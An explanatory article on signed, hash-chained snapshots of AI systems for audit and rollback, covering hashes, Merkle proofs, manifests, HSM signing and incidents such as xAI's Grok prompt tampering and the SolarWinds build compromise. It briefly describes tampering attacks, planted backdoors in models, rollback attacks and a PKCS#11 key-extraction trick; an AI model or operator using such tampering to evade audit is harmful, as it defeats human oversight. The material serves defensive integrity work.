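# Signed Snapshots of AI Systems for Audit and Rollback: Hardware-Held Keys and Provenance Chains

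## What signed snapshots are for, and the cryptography behind them

A signed snapshot of an AI system records everything that determines the system's behaviour at one moment: the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the configuration, and the software that runs them. A tamper-resistant device signs the record with a key that never leaves the device, and each new record refers to the previous one, forming a chain. The chain must let an auditor establish exactly which system was running on a given date, perhaps months after something went wrong. It must also let an operator whose newest version has started to misbehave return to the last version that worked and be sure it is that version.

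Companies already number their releases and keep backups, which can be enough for audit and rollback when nobody tampers with them. But anyone with enough access can move a version number to a different set of files, or change the files in a backup, and nobody will spot the change by reading the files. Google described a model as "an uninspectable collection of weights" when it announced a software library for signing models.

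### Who has reason to distrust whom

Signed snapshots involve four parties. The developer trains the model, the key custodian holds the key used to sign snapshots, and the operator runs the model for users. The auditor, who might be a regulator or an accident investigator, checks the record afterwards.

One reason to sign models, according to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), is that the team that trains a foundation model is generally not the team that deploys it. Google describes at least three stages (training a large model, fine-tuning it for a task, and building it into an application) and notes that different teams or companies usually handle them, passing the model along through public or internal hubs. Someone could tamper with the model at any of these handovers.

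The developer has reason to distrust the hubs and operators downstream, who could alter the model and leave the developer with the blame. The operator has reason to worry that the model could be altered during delivery, or that the developer could quietly swap it. The custodian has to be wary of whoever submits material for signing, because a custodian typically sees only a short string of characters and cannot judge the model from that. The custodian can also sign anything, so everyone else has to be wary of the custodian.

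The auditor is in the worst position. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), a proposed standard for running AI on users' own devices, calls ordinary server logs "self-certifying" because the organisation that writes the log also controls the system that could change it. Inside a large AI company, the developer, the custodian and the operator may all be departments of one firm, so the auditor has to distrust all three. This case is hard because a signature that settles a dispute between two companies may settle very little when one company holds both the model and the key.

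### Hash functions and digests

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any practical size into a short output of fixed length, called the digest. SHA-256, standardised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, whether the input is one word or a terabyte of weights. The digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Digests are used to detect whether a message has changed since its digest was computed (Dang, 2012, *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)*).

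NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) sets out two properties that a hash function needs. It must be one-way, meaning that nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a digest chosen in advance, and collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same digest. Collisions must exist, since there are more possible files than digests, but finding one for SHA-256 by brute force would take about 2^128 attempts. Collision resistance is essential for snapshots because a developer who could build a harmless model and a harmful one with the same digest could show the auditor the harmless model and run the harmful one.

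A digest also lets a company commit itself to a model without revealing its weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents a scheme for auditing cloud companies that fine-tune their own secret models for customers. Customers may distrust digests that come from the provider, so one safeguard is that the provider must publish the digest of its base model before any customer signs a contract. It then cannot substitute a different base model if a dispute arises.

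### Signatures, key pairs and certificates

Anyone can compute a digest, so a digital signature is needed to show who issued it. The signer holds a key pair, made up of a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to turn a digest into a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that signature against the file.

A toy version of RSA, one of the three techniques that NIST approves, shows how signing works. The shared modulus is 33, the public key is 3 and the private key is 7. To sign a file whose digest is 4, the signer computes 4^7 mod 33 (the remainder after dividing 4^7 by 33), which is 16. The verifier computes 16^3 mod 33, gets 4, and compares that with the digest of the file in hand. If someone has altered the file and its digest is now 5, the check fails. Anyone can break this example by factoring 33 into 3 ×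 11 and using the factors to work out the private key. Real RSA pads the digest first and uses a modulus of 2,048 bits or more, which nobody knows how to factor in a useful time on an ordinary computer.

NIST does not expect any of the signature algorithms in its 2023 standard to withstand attacks by a large quantum computer. This matters for a record that somebody may need to check in twenty years. NIST's *Digital Signatures* project now includes two newer standards, FIPS 204 and FIPS 205, which came out of its work on quantum-resistant cryptography.

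A signature gives the auditor what NIST calls non-repudiation, which a bare digest can't provide. The recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence that the signatory made it. A developer who has signed a snapshot cannot easily disown it later without claiming that someone stole or misused the key. That claim can be plausible, so much of the design concerns where the key is kept.

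A valid signature does not prove who owns the key. In NIST's example, a stranger makes a working key pair, signs something with it and passes the signature off as the US President's. The signature will verify. A certificate deals with this by tying a public key to a named owner. It might state, in effect, "this public key belongs to the release team at Example Labs". A certification authority, which the verifier already trusts, signs the certificate. The verifier checks the authority's signature on the certificate, and then the release team's signature on the snapshot. The verifier now depends on the authority, which may be careless or dishonest.

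### Checking one file out of four

A snapshot contains many files, and an auditor may have the right to see only some of them. A Merkle tree lets the auditor check those files without seeing the others. Each leaf of the tree is the digest of one file, and each node above is the digest of the two nodes below it, joined end to end. The digest at the top, called the root, represents the whole set. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) defines the tree for public logs of website certificates, but the same construction works for files.

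This example uses four files: two halves of the weights, a tokenizer (which cuts text into units the model can process) and a configuration file. H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining end to end.

```
         root
        /    \
       g      h
      / \    / \
     a   b  c   d

a = H(weights, first half)     b = H(weights, second half)
c = H(tokenizer)               d = H(configuration)
g = H(a ‖ b)    h = H(c ‖ d)    root = H(g ‖ h)
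```

Suppose the developer has signed the root, and the auditor has only the configuration file. The developer sends the auditor two digests, c and g. The auditor computes d from the file, then h from c and d, then the root from g and h, and compares the result with the signed root. If they match, the configuration belongs to the snapshot, and the auditor has seen neither the weights nor the tokenizer. A forged configuration would pass only if the forger had found a collision. The list of extra digests, here 64 bytes, is called an inclusion proof. It grows slowly with the number of files, and a tree of a million files needs about twenty digests.

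Laurie and colleagues put a 0 byte in front of every file before hashing and a 1 byte in front of every joined pair. Without those prefixes, someone could present the string a ‖ b as a file, and its digest, g, would match a legitimate entry in the tree. A digest of a short, guessable file also reveals the file's contents, because anyone can hash guesses until one matches, so a developer who wants to hide a one-page configuration has to mix in a random value before hashing.

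### The hardware

The design uses three pieces of hardware security throughout. One is the *hardware security module (HSM)*, which NIST defines as a physical device that safeguards cryptographic keys and does cryptographic processing. The HSM receives a request and returns a signature, while the private key stays inside the device.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor mode that isolates code and data from the machine's operator and can report what it is running. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, cautions that TEEs were not designed to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries such as nation-states.

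Remote attestation is a hardware-signed statement that tells an outside party what software or data a machine has loaded. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published by the internet standards body IETF, an "attester" produces the evidence, a "verifier" appraises it and a "relying party" acts on the result.

### Integrity, authenticity, provenance and freshness

People who say they have "verified" a model may mean any of four things. Integrity means that the bytes are unchanged since someone recorded their digest. Authenticity means that they were signed with a given key. Provenance is evidence of who made the model, from what inputs and by what process. Freshness means that the bytes are current. Passing any one of these checks does not guarantee that a model will pass the next.

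A digest check can confirm a model's integrity without establishing its authenticity. If an intruder replaces both a model on a mirror site and the text file listing its digests, an operator who downloads them will find that every digest matches, even though the developer never signed those bytes.

A signature can establish a model's authenticity without establishing its provenance. For example, an intruder could get into the training cluster and plant a backdoor, a behaviour that only certain inputs trigger, and the release team could unknowingly sign the finished model. The signature would be genuine and made with the right key, but the model would not have come from the clean process that everyone assumed. Google acknowledges this limit, saying that signing during training and verifying before every use protects the user "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised".

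An accurate provenance record doesn't show that a version is current. Suppose a developer releases version 7 with a complete and honest record of how it was made, finds a dangerous flaw, and replaces it with version 8. An attacker who controls the operator's download link can deliver version 7 again, and everything in its record will still be true. The Update Framework's *Security* page, which describes an open design for protecting software updates, calls this a rollback attack. It also lists the indefinite freeze attack, in which the attacker keeps serving files the client has already seen, so the client never learns that version 8 exists. Signatures alone don't prevent either attack, because the signature on version 7 remains valid after version 8 is released.

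Unlike the other properties, freshness cannot be established from the file itself. One remedy in the IETF architecture is a nonce, an unpredictable number that the verifier sends and the machine must include in its signed reply. The reply must then be newer than the nonce, but the measurements in it may be older, because a machine could measure its software at start-up, store the result and sign it much later. Timestamps would be simpler, but they need a clock that the verifier can trust, and according to the IETF architecture, many trusted execution environments have to rely on a clock outside their own protection.

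An operator who returns to version 7 on purpose installs the same genuine old version, byte for byte, as an attacker who forces the rollback. Only a record of who authorised the return shows which of the two happened.

A model may also have all four properties and still be bad. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields' claims about each other, points out that a digest of the weights identifies a model without showing that it deserves trust, and that there is no generally effective way to find backdoors, even with access to the weights.

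### The design in five steps

1. **Capture.** The developer or operator copies everything that fixes the system's behaviour at that moment. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that treats weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets as a single unit.

2. **Hash.** Software computes a digest of each file and writes them all into a manifest, a list of the snapshot's files and settings.

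3. **Sign.** A hardware security module signs the manifest as a whole. If it signed each file separately, an attacker could pair the weights of version 7 with the configuration of version 5, and every signature would pass. The Update Framework calls this a mix-and-match attack.

4. **Link to the previous record.** Each manifest includes the digest of the record before it. In practice this has to happen before the signing, or the signature will not cover the link. *MammothDP* (2026), a system for training decision trees on private data, uses the simplest form of such a chain: history_n = hash(history_{n−1} ‖ data_n). *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) applies the idea to model weights, with a proof that altering one old set of weights invalidates that link and every later one, so that a validator need only check the newest value. There is a catch. An operator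 who holds the whole chain can recompute everything from the altered record onwards, and can sign it all again if the key is within reach. The auditor therefore needs to have received the newest value earlier, and to have kept it somewhere the operator cannot edit.

5. **Verify before use.** Google wants this check every time a model changes hands: when someone uploads it to a hub, selects it for deployment or feeds it into another training run. *MammothDP* builds a freshness check into the same step. Its trusted execution environment loads the saved model together with the history value stored beside it, and proceeds only if that value matches a copy held separately. An old saved state carries an old history value, so the environment refuses to run it, however genuine it is.

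## What a snapshot of an AI system has to contain

Suppose a retailer runs an assistant that answers customers' questions about their orders, keeps notes on each customer and can issue refunds of up to €50. The assistant uses a language model with 70 billion parameters, or weights. The retailer takes a snapshot, S1, when the assistant goes live on 2 March. On 16 March it rewrites the system prompt, the standing instructions that the software puts before every conversation, and takes S2. On 6 April it replaces the weights with a version fine-tuned on past customer conversations, and takes S3. The fine-tuned version later proves faulty, and the assistant starts refunding people who never placed an order.

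S1 and S2 have the same weights, so the digests of their weights are identical, even though a customer might get a different answer from each. Anyone who wants to know which assistant refused a refund on 20 March needs a record of much more than the weights.

### The parts that change behaviour

| Component | What a change to it can do | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Weight files | Alter anything the model does | Files |
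| Architecture configuration | Assemble the same weights into a different network | File |
| Tokenizer | Turn the same text into different numbers | File |
| Adapters | Retrain the model without touching its weight files | Files |
| Quantization | Introduce rounding errors | Files and settings |
| System prompt | Give the model different instructions | File, often completed live |
| Sampling settings | Make answers more or less random | Settings, sometimes chosen per request |
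| Safety classifiers | Block or let through different requests and answers | Files and thresholds |
| Retrieval index | Put different documents in front of the model | Live database |
| Tool permissions | Let the model take different actions | Settings, sometimes live |
| Inference software | Compute different results from identical weights | Files, plus live routing between servers |
| Agent's stored memory | Carry different past events into new conversations | Live database |

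Adapters make it easy to change a model without changing its main files. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular method of fine-tuning, leaves a weight matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W is 8,192 by 8,192, it contains about 67 million numbers, while B and A at rank 16 contain 262,144 in total, or 1/256 as many. The base model's digest will still match even if the adapter makes the model behave badly. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, therefore want the operator to measure both parts and bind them together cryptographically.

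Quantization, which rounds the weights to fewer bits to save memory, creates the opposite difficulty. At 4 bits per weight, the retailer's model shrinks from 140 GB to 35 GB and its digest changes completely, although everyone involved considers it the same model. The manifest should include the original's digest and the exact conversion settings. An auditor with access to the original can then repeat the conversion and compare the digests, if the conversion gives the same output every time.

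Settings that take up only a few bytes can greatly change how an AI system behaves. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Raising the "temperature" makes unlikely tokens more likely to be picked, while "top-p" sampling discards the least likely ones. A safety classifier is usually a separate model that scores requests or answers, and moving its cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 changes which ones it lets through without altering any weights.

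### Would a digest of the weights have shown the change?

On 14 May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. According to the company statement that VentureBeat reproduced, someone had modified the bot's prompt without authorization at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change bypassed the company's code review for prompt changes. xAI promised to publish its system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

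If that account is right, the change at 3:15 would have altered a digest of the prompt but not a digest of the weights. But someone who can get around code review can probably also skip taking a snapshot, so the record helps only if the serving software rejects any prompt without a signed manifest. The only evidence for the cause is xAI's own account, and VentureBeat noted that the company gave no names or technical detail about the change.

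xAI's published prompts were a poor substitute for a record of what ran. In July 2025 Grok posted pro-Hitler remarks, and xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot. The update was active for 16 hours and was, in xAI's words, quoted by NDTV, "independent of the underlying language model". According to xAI's technical explanation, reproduced by Simon Willison (2025), its staff experimented with the bot's instructions and found three lines responsible, including one that told the bot not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Willison noticed that this line was missing from xAI's published history of system prompts.

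Other companies' published prompts have gaps too. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) cites a report by Willison that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, leaves the descriptions of various tools out of its published prompts. The operator should therefore capture the complete text as it enters the model, after all other software has added its part. If that text varies with the date or the customer's name, the snapshot must include the template and the code that fills it in.

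Serving software can change a model's answers without anyone touching the prompt. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes several weeks of degraded answers from Claude to three infrastructure bugs:

- **Routing.** From 5 August, some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. After a routine load-balancing change on 29 August it grew, reaching 16% in the worst hour.
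- **Corrupted output.** On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured servers that use Google's TPU chips. A performance optimization sometimes gave high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so that an English question might get an answer with Thai characters in the middle. Anthropic rolled the change back on 2 September.
- **Token selection.** In late August Anthropic rewrote its sampling code and removed a workaround from December 2024. The workaround had been hiding a fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. With the workaround gone, the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, though only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

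A digest of the weights would have missed all three. A snapshot that covered the server configuration would have shown the change behind the corrupted output, and one that covered the sampling code would have shown the rewrite. The routing error is harder to catch, because each server's manifest could have been accurate while requests went to the wrong server. The operator has to record the routing rules and log which group of servers answered each request.

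Anthropic admitted that it knew complaints were increasing but "lacked a clear way to connect these to each of our recent changes". Complete snapshots would have given its engineers a dated list of changes to check. They would still have had to find the harmful ones, and a record can't guarantee that a fault will recur. The token-selection bug came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on.

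### Recording the software environment

A snapshot has to list enough software to reveal the differences that matter without reporting many irrelevant ones. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) tests a small Python library that is meant to strike this balance. When a developer saves a model, the library writes a manifest next to it with the file's SHA-256 digest, the Python version, the platform, and the versions of up to nine machine-learning packages. Before anyone loads the model, the library checks the digest and compares the packages that its rules treat as relevant to that kind of model. For a model built with scikit-learn, a common machine-learning package, those are scikit-learn and three supporting packages.

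Dhekne tested the library in 14 scenarios, saving a model in one software environment and checking it in another. In ten, a relevant package had changed, sometimes by as little as scikit-learn 1.5.1 to 1.5.2, and the library identified the right package every time. In the other four, nothing relevant had changed and the library reported nothing, even when six unrelated packages had new versions. When scikit-learn was updated along with those six, the library identified scikit-learn as the relevant change.

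These tests check whether the library follows rules that the same project wrote, and Dhekne warns against reading the results as a detection rate. The rules can also be wrong about what matters. One scenario included an update to pandas, a package for handling tables of data, and the library ignored the update, as its rules required. If a team prepared a model's inputs with pandas, that update could still change the predictions.

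Eight further scenarios tested what an attacker could get past the library. Some used its optional authentication code (HMAC), a digest computed with a secret key that the producer and the checker share.

| What the attacker does | Result |
|---|---|
| Changes the model, leaves the manifest alone | Rejected |
| Edits the digest in an unsigned manifest | Rejected |
| Replaces an authenticated pair of model and manifest with an unsigned pair | Rejected |
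| Replaces the pair, using a key the checker does not trust | Rejected |
| Replaces the model and its unsigned manifest together | Accepted |
| Edits the model's descriptive details in an unsigned manifest | Accepted |
| Replaces the pair, using the shared key | Accepted |
| Puts back an older, genuine pair | Accepted |

Dhekne predicted all eight results, including the four acceptances. Anyone who can check an HMAC can also forge one, so the retailer could not use it to prove to an auditor that the developer had approved S1. A signature made with a private key avoids that problem but does not prevent the rollback attack in the last row.

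Modelstamp doesn't cover PyTorch, the framework behind many large language models, and it doesn't record graphics drivers or compiler settings, so it would not have helped with Anthropic's bugs. For a system like the retailer's, it makes more sense to store a digest of the whole software image along with a readable list of versions. Investigators can start with the list and use the digest to detect changes to anything the list leaves out. Companies that use several kinds of hardware need an entry for each. Anthropic, for example, runs Claude on three families of chips, and each needs its own optimizations.

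### Capturing live state

Unlike a weight file, which stays fixed while the operator hashes it, the retrieval index and the customer notes keep changing during the copy because customers are still using the assistant. Suppose the operator copies the index at 09:00 and the notes at 09:05. At 09:02, the assistant adds a delivery report to the index and writes a note that refers to it. The snapshot will contain the note but not the report, a combination that never existed in the running system.

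The simplest fix is to stop all writes until the copy is finished, which a shop can do overnight but a service with millions of users can't. Alternatively, every database can take its changes from a single numbered log. The operator then picks an entry and exports each database as it stood just after that entry. The export has to list records in a fixed order, because two databases with the same contents may store them differently on disk and so give different digests.

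The operator can leave out caches that the software can rebuild, but not conversation history. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic meant its coding tool, Claude Code, to clear the model's earlier reasoning once after a session had been idle, but a bug in 2026 cleared it on every turn. A snapshot of the caching code would have shown that something had changed, but an investigator would also need a log of the conversation to see what was in the model's context at a given moment.

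Claude Code had other changes around the same time, including a new default for how much reasoning the model does and a prompt line that capped the text between tool calls at 25 words. Weeks of internal testing had shown no problem with the prompt line. InfoQ reports that broader tests later showed a 3% drop in quality. Anthropic explained that each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. An operator who releases changes to some users before others therefore needs a snapshot for each group and a record of which group each user was in.

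Some state lies outside the system. For example, a snapshot can include the record of a refund, but restoring an earlier snapshot won't reverse the payment.

### A manifest for S1

Here is a short manifest for the retailer's first snapshot, with invented digests cut to four characters:

```
snapshot      S1
captured      2026-03-02 09:00 UTC
previous      none
weights       140 files of 1 GB, 16-bit            7c1e...
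hash method   SHA-256, Merkle tree, 1 GB pieces
architecture  config.json                          a94b...
tokenizer     tokenizer.json                       03fd...
adapters      none
quantization  none
prompt        template and the code that fills it  e660...
sampling      temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95
classifier    refund filter, threshold 0.8         51b7...
tools         read orders; refund up to 50 EUR
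software      server image, drivers, compiler flags  c8d2...
routing       all requests to server group A
index         export at log entry 48210            2f09...
memory        export at log entry 48210            b31a...
```

The manifest for S2 would have a new digest on the prompt line, and S3 would have a new one on the weights line. The index and memory lines would change in both, simply because the assistant had been in use. An auditor comparing S1 with S2 could ignore those two lines when asking what the operator had deliberately changed, but would need them to explain a particular answer. (The OpenSSF format for signed models has its own manifest, which covers a narrower range of things.)

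The manifest is enough to identify S1, but the operator also has to keep the files themselves to restore it. Storing each file under its own digest saves space because S1 and S2 can share one copy of the weights. S2 then adds little beyond the new prompt and the latest database exports. S3 needs another 140 GB, because a full fine-tune can change any of the weights. If the operator had trained an adapter instead, it would have needed to store only the adapter.

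### Training checkpoints and their size

A deployment snapshot like S1 contains what the operator needs to run the assistant. To continue training the model exactly where it left off, a developer needs a training checkpoint, which also includes the optimizer state, the state of the random number generators and the position in the training data. Without the position, the model may train on some text twice and skip other text. Anyone who wants to rerun part of the training as a check also needs a training checkpoint.

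The optimizer is the procedure that adjusts the weights, and the widely used Adam optimizer keeps two running averages for every weight. If g is the latest gradient (a number indicating which way to move the weight, and how strongly), Adam updates them as follows:

```
m = β1·m + (1 − β1)·g
v = β2·v + (1 − β2)·g²
```

Adam then moves the weight by an amount roughly proportional to m/√v. A developer who restarts with m and v at zero will get different steps, and so a different model, even with the same weights and data.

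The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB at 2 bytes each. A training checkpoint needs more space per weight, typically 2 bytes for the working copy, 4 for a more precise master copy, and 4 for each of Adam's two averages, or 14 bytes in total. For a model with a trillion parameters, that comes to 14 TB, seven times the 2 TB needed to run it. A developer who saved such a checkpoint every hour would produce 336 TB a day. Keeping a 32-byte digest of every checkpoint takes almost no space, but the developer will probably delete most of the checkpoint files, and nobody can resume or rerun training from a digest.

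### How long the hashing takes

SHA-256 works through its input in 64-byte blocks, and each step needs the result of the previous one, so a second processor core can't start halfway through a file. Dhekne measured this kind of serial hashing at about 307 MiB (322 MB) per second. The test used files already in memory cache, and other machines will give different speeds. At that rate, the retailer's 140 GB would take a little over 7 minutes and the 14 TB checkpoint about 12 hours.

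Splitting the input into pieces and hashing them in parallel avoids the limit. If the retailer splits its weights into 140 pieces of 1 GB, 32 cores can hash them in about 16 seconds, provided the storage can deliver about 10 GB per second. The software then joins the 140 digests into a Merkle tree and puts the root in the manifest. A cluster training a trillion-parameter model already spreads the checkpoint over many machines. If 128 machines hold equal shares, each could hash its 109 GB in under 6 minutes on a single core.

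Splitting the same weights into pieces of a different size changes the root of the tree, which also differs from the digest that an ordinary hashing tool would give. The manifest for S1 therefore records the hash method. Without it, an auditor could compute a different root from genuine files and conclude that someone had tampered with them.

The tree also saves work when only part of a model changes. If one of the 140 pieces is different, the software rehashes that gigabyte in about 3 seconds and recomputes at most eight digests on the way up to the root. This helps with adapters, or with fine-tuning that leaves most layers frozen, but not with S3, where any piece may have changed. The shortcut relies on stored digests for the pieces assumed to be unchanged. Spoczynski and Melara warn that these can go stale and that attackers can target them. An operator can use the shortcut for routine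 releases but should read every byte when checking a model after an incident.

Spoczynski and Melara, of Intel, propose moving the hashing to the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model. They wrote SHA-256 and SHA-384 code for Intel GPUs and describe connecting it to the PyTorch framework and to a tool for tracking models' origins. Many models are too big for one GPU's memory, so their method loads and hashes one piece at a time, freeing the memory after each, then builds the tree from the hashes. The hardware attestation in their design is not yet available because it depends on a future Intel technology for linking GPUs to a trusted execution environment.

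The speeds they give are best read as projections. They say GPU hashing cuts the check on a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, but give no timings to support this. The claim is plausible, since the connection they describe between main memory and the GPU could carry 100 GB in about 3 seconds. They also promise less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which would be more than 30 times as fast as that connection, so it could apply only to weights already in the GPU's memory.

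Their estimates for ordinary processors aren't quite consistent either. They estimate that checking 10,000 models of 50 GB each, one after another, would take 50 to 100 hours, or 18 to 36 seconds per model, but elsewhere they say that a single 100 GB model can take several minutes. At the speed Dhekne measured, checking the 10,000 models would take about 18 days.

The retailer has little need for GPU hashing because ordinary processor cores can already hash its weights fast enough. GPU hashing makes more sense for a company that checks thousands of models a day, or for one that wants to hash the copy in GPU memory because someone could alter the weights between the check and the loading.

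## What a signature from a hardware security module proves

The retailer now has a manifest for S1 and wants a signature that an auditor will still accept years later, so it keeps its signing key in a hardware security module (HSM). Programs reach the device through PKCS #11, an interface that works with HSMs from different makers. *PKCS #11 Specification Version 3.1* (2023), from the industry standards body OASIS, defines the interface.

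### One signing request

1. A program on an ordinary server hashes the weights and the other files, writes the digests into the manifest and hashes the manifest. That leaves 32 bytes.
2. The program opens a session with the HSM and logs in with a PIN.
3. It looks up the signing key by its label. The HSM returns a handle, a number that refers to the key without revealing it.
4. The program sends the handle, the name of a signature algorithm and the 32 bytes.
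5. The HSM checks that the user has logged in, that the key's settings permit signing, and that any further approvals the owner requires have arrived.
6. The HSM computes the signature and returns it. With a key on the P-256 elliptic curve, a common choice, the signature is 64 bytes long.

Sigstore's *model-signing* (2025), an open-source Python package, hashes a model's files in software and signs with an HSM key if the user supplies a PKCS#11 address in place of a key file. The address can contain the PIN or point to a file that holds it. An intruder who takes over the server can therefore probably find the PIN and request signatures without stealing the key.

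The weights never reach the HSM. If the program sent 32 random bytes in step 4, the HSM would sign those too. The signature proves that somebody who could pass the HSM's checks had it sign this digest with this key. It doesn't prove that the digest belongs to a model, let alone that the model is safe or that anyone ran it. Sending all 140 GB through the HSM would show that the requester had the bytes, but not where they came from.

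The HSM always signs 32 bytes, so the signing time doesn't depend on the size of the model. If a slow device takes a tenth of a second to sign, hashing the retailer's weights takes more than 4,000 times as long on one core (7 minutes) and about 160 times as long on 32 cores. Signing in hardware therefore adds almost nothing to the wait, and nearly all the work happens on the server, outside the HSM's protection.

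### Keys that cannot leave

In PKCS#11, a key with the "sensitive" attribute never leaves the device in readable form, and a key that isn't "extractable" can't leave even in encrypted form.

An attacker can use two legitimate commands to steal a signing key that is sensitive but extractable. The first tells the HSM to encrypt the signing key under a second key. The second tells the HSM to decrypt the result with that second key, as though it were an ordinary message, and the HSM returns the signing key unencrypted. This works if the second key's settings allow it both to encrypt keys and to decrypt data.

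Futurex, an HSM maker, publishes sample code for creating a signing key. The sample marks the private key as sensitive but doesn't set the extractable attribute, so a developer who copies it relies on the product's default.

An auditor should also ask whether the key was ever extractable, and whether the HSM generated it or someone imported it from a file that may have been copied. PKCS#11 has attributes for both. Some HSMs can sign a statement of a key's attributes with another key that the manufacturer installed, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on the retailer's word.

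Even a well-configured key usually exists in more than one place. If the retailer's only HSM failed, the retailer could never sign with that key again, so HSM manufacturers let owners copy keys in encrypted form to a second HSM. The auditor needs to know how many devices hold the key and who controls each one.

### Who can get a signature

PKCS#11 separates the security officer, who sets up the device and issues the user's PIN, from the user, who operates the private keys. The officer can't sign anything directly, but on many devices can reset the user's PIN and log in as the user, so the two roles provide little separation if a company lets the officer work alone.

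The owner can also require approval from several people, such as any three out of five (an "m of n" scheme). One method splits the secret that unlocks the key. In a toy version that requires two people out of three, the secret is 7 and the device picks a random multiplier, 3. Person x receives the share (7 + 3x) mod 11, so persons 1, 2 and 3 receive 10, 2 and 5. Two points determine a line, so any two people can recover the 7, but a single share fits every possible secret equally well. For three out of five, the device uses a parabola. Other HSMs keep the secret whole and count signed approvals.

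An attacker would have to corrupt or fool three of the five approvers, and fooling them is probably easier. Each approver sees a 64-character digest on a screen, and if all three read it from the same server, they have approved whatever that server contains. For the approval to mean much, each person has to compute the digest on a separate machine. The retailer can't do this for hourly snapshots, so it would need one key that signs automatic records and another that requires human approval to sign releases.

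An auditor can compare the HSM's own log with the retailer's records. If the device has counted 412 signatures and the retailer can produce only 411 signed manifests, the device has made a signature that the retailer has not accounted for. But the log covers only signatures made on the device, so a thief who has copied the key can sign elsewhere without leaving an entry.

### What FIPS 140-3 tests

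Buyers often judge an HSM by FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic devices and software. An independent laboratory tests the product and reports to NIST, which issues a certificate. Encryption Consulting's *FIPS 140-3* lists eleven areas of testing, including a new one for attacks that work out a key from side effects such as power use or timing, without opening the device. Other areas include physical security, login, key management and the device's self-tests.

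The standard has four levels. Level 1 requires little physical protection. At level 2, tampering must leave visible marks, and at level 3, the device must erase its keys when somebody opens the cover. Level 4 adds protection against attackers who drill in from any side or push the temperature or voltage out of range.

According to Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*, the certificate has to match the exact firmware version in use, not just the product family. Being on the list of products that laboratories are still testing isn't enough either. NIST has no detailed information about those products until a laboratory submits its report, according to its *IUT List*.

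NIST set 21 September 2026 as the last day new systems could use devices validated under the older FIPS 140-2. After that, those devices' certificates would move to a historical list. If the retailer signed S1 on such a device in March 2026, the certificate was active at the time, but an auditor checking a year later would find it listed as historical. The retailer should therefore save a copy of the certificate's entry when it signs.

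None of this testing covers what the owner chooses to sign.

### Other hardware that can hold a key

An HSM guards its key well but receives very little information about the model. Three other kinds of hardware can measure more.

| Device | Where the key is | What it can measure | Whom the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSM | In a separate tamper-resistant device | Only the digest or manifest that software sends | The maker, everyone who can request a signature, and whoever runs the server that does the hashing |
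| Trusted platform module (TPM) | In a small chip on the computer's main board, or in firmware | Digests of start-up software, and anything else that software reports | The maker, and the authors of the code that reports the digests |
| Trusted execution environment (TEE) | In memory that the operator can't read, protected by secrets inside the processor | The code it loads and any file that code reads, including weights | The processor's maker and the authors of the code inside |
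| Root of trust on an AI chip | In the AI chip itself | Usually the chip's firmware and settings; some proposals add the weights in its memory | The chip's maker |

A TPM keeps running totals of what a machine has loaded. Software can change a total only by submitting a digest, which the TPM hashes together with the old total, so later software can't erase an earlier entry. However, if the reporting software submits the digest of a clean file and loads a different one, the total will be the same as if the clean file had been loaded.

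Some small devices have no safe place to store a key. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi, 2026) surveys ways to derive the key from tiny manufacturing differences between chips instead. When a memory chip powers up, its cells settle at 0 or 1 in a pattern particular to that chip. Heat, voltage changes and age can flip some of the bits, which is a problem because the key has to produce the same signatures for years.

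For the retailer, the most useful arrangement combines a TEE with an HSM. Code inside the TEE reads the weights, hashes them and requests the signature, and the HSM accepts requests only from that code. A signature then shows that a known program computed the signed digest from files it read. An HSM alone can establish far less. This proof still depends on the TEE withstanding physical attack, and it does not show whether the weights were any good.

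Every row of the table includes the hardware's maker. Publishing the firmware at least lets outsiders inspect part of what they are trusting. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) mentions published firmware, drivers and software for its Azure Integrated HSM.

### SolarWinds: a genuine signature on altered software

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program for monitoring computer networks. Attackers broke into the server that compiled Orion's source code and installed a tool, described in CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, that checked every second whether a build had started. When it found an Orion build, it replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, waited for the build to finish and then restored the original.

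The attackers took care not to break anything. Their tool checked the digest of the original file before replacing it, probably to make sure the altered version would be compatible. It also suppressed compiler warnings about the added code, since a failed build or a warning might have led a developer to investigate.

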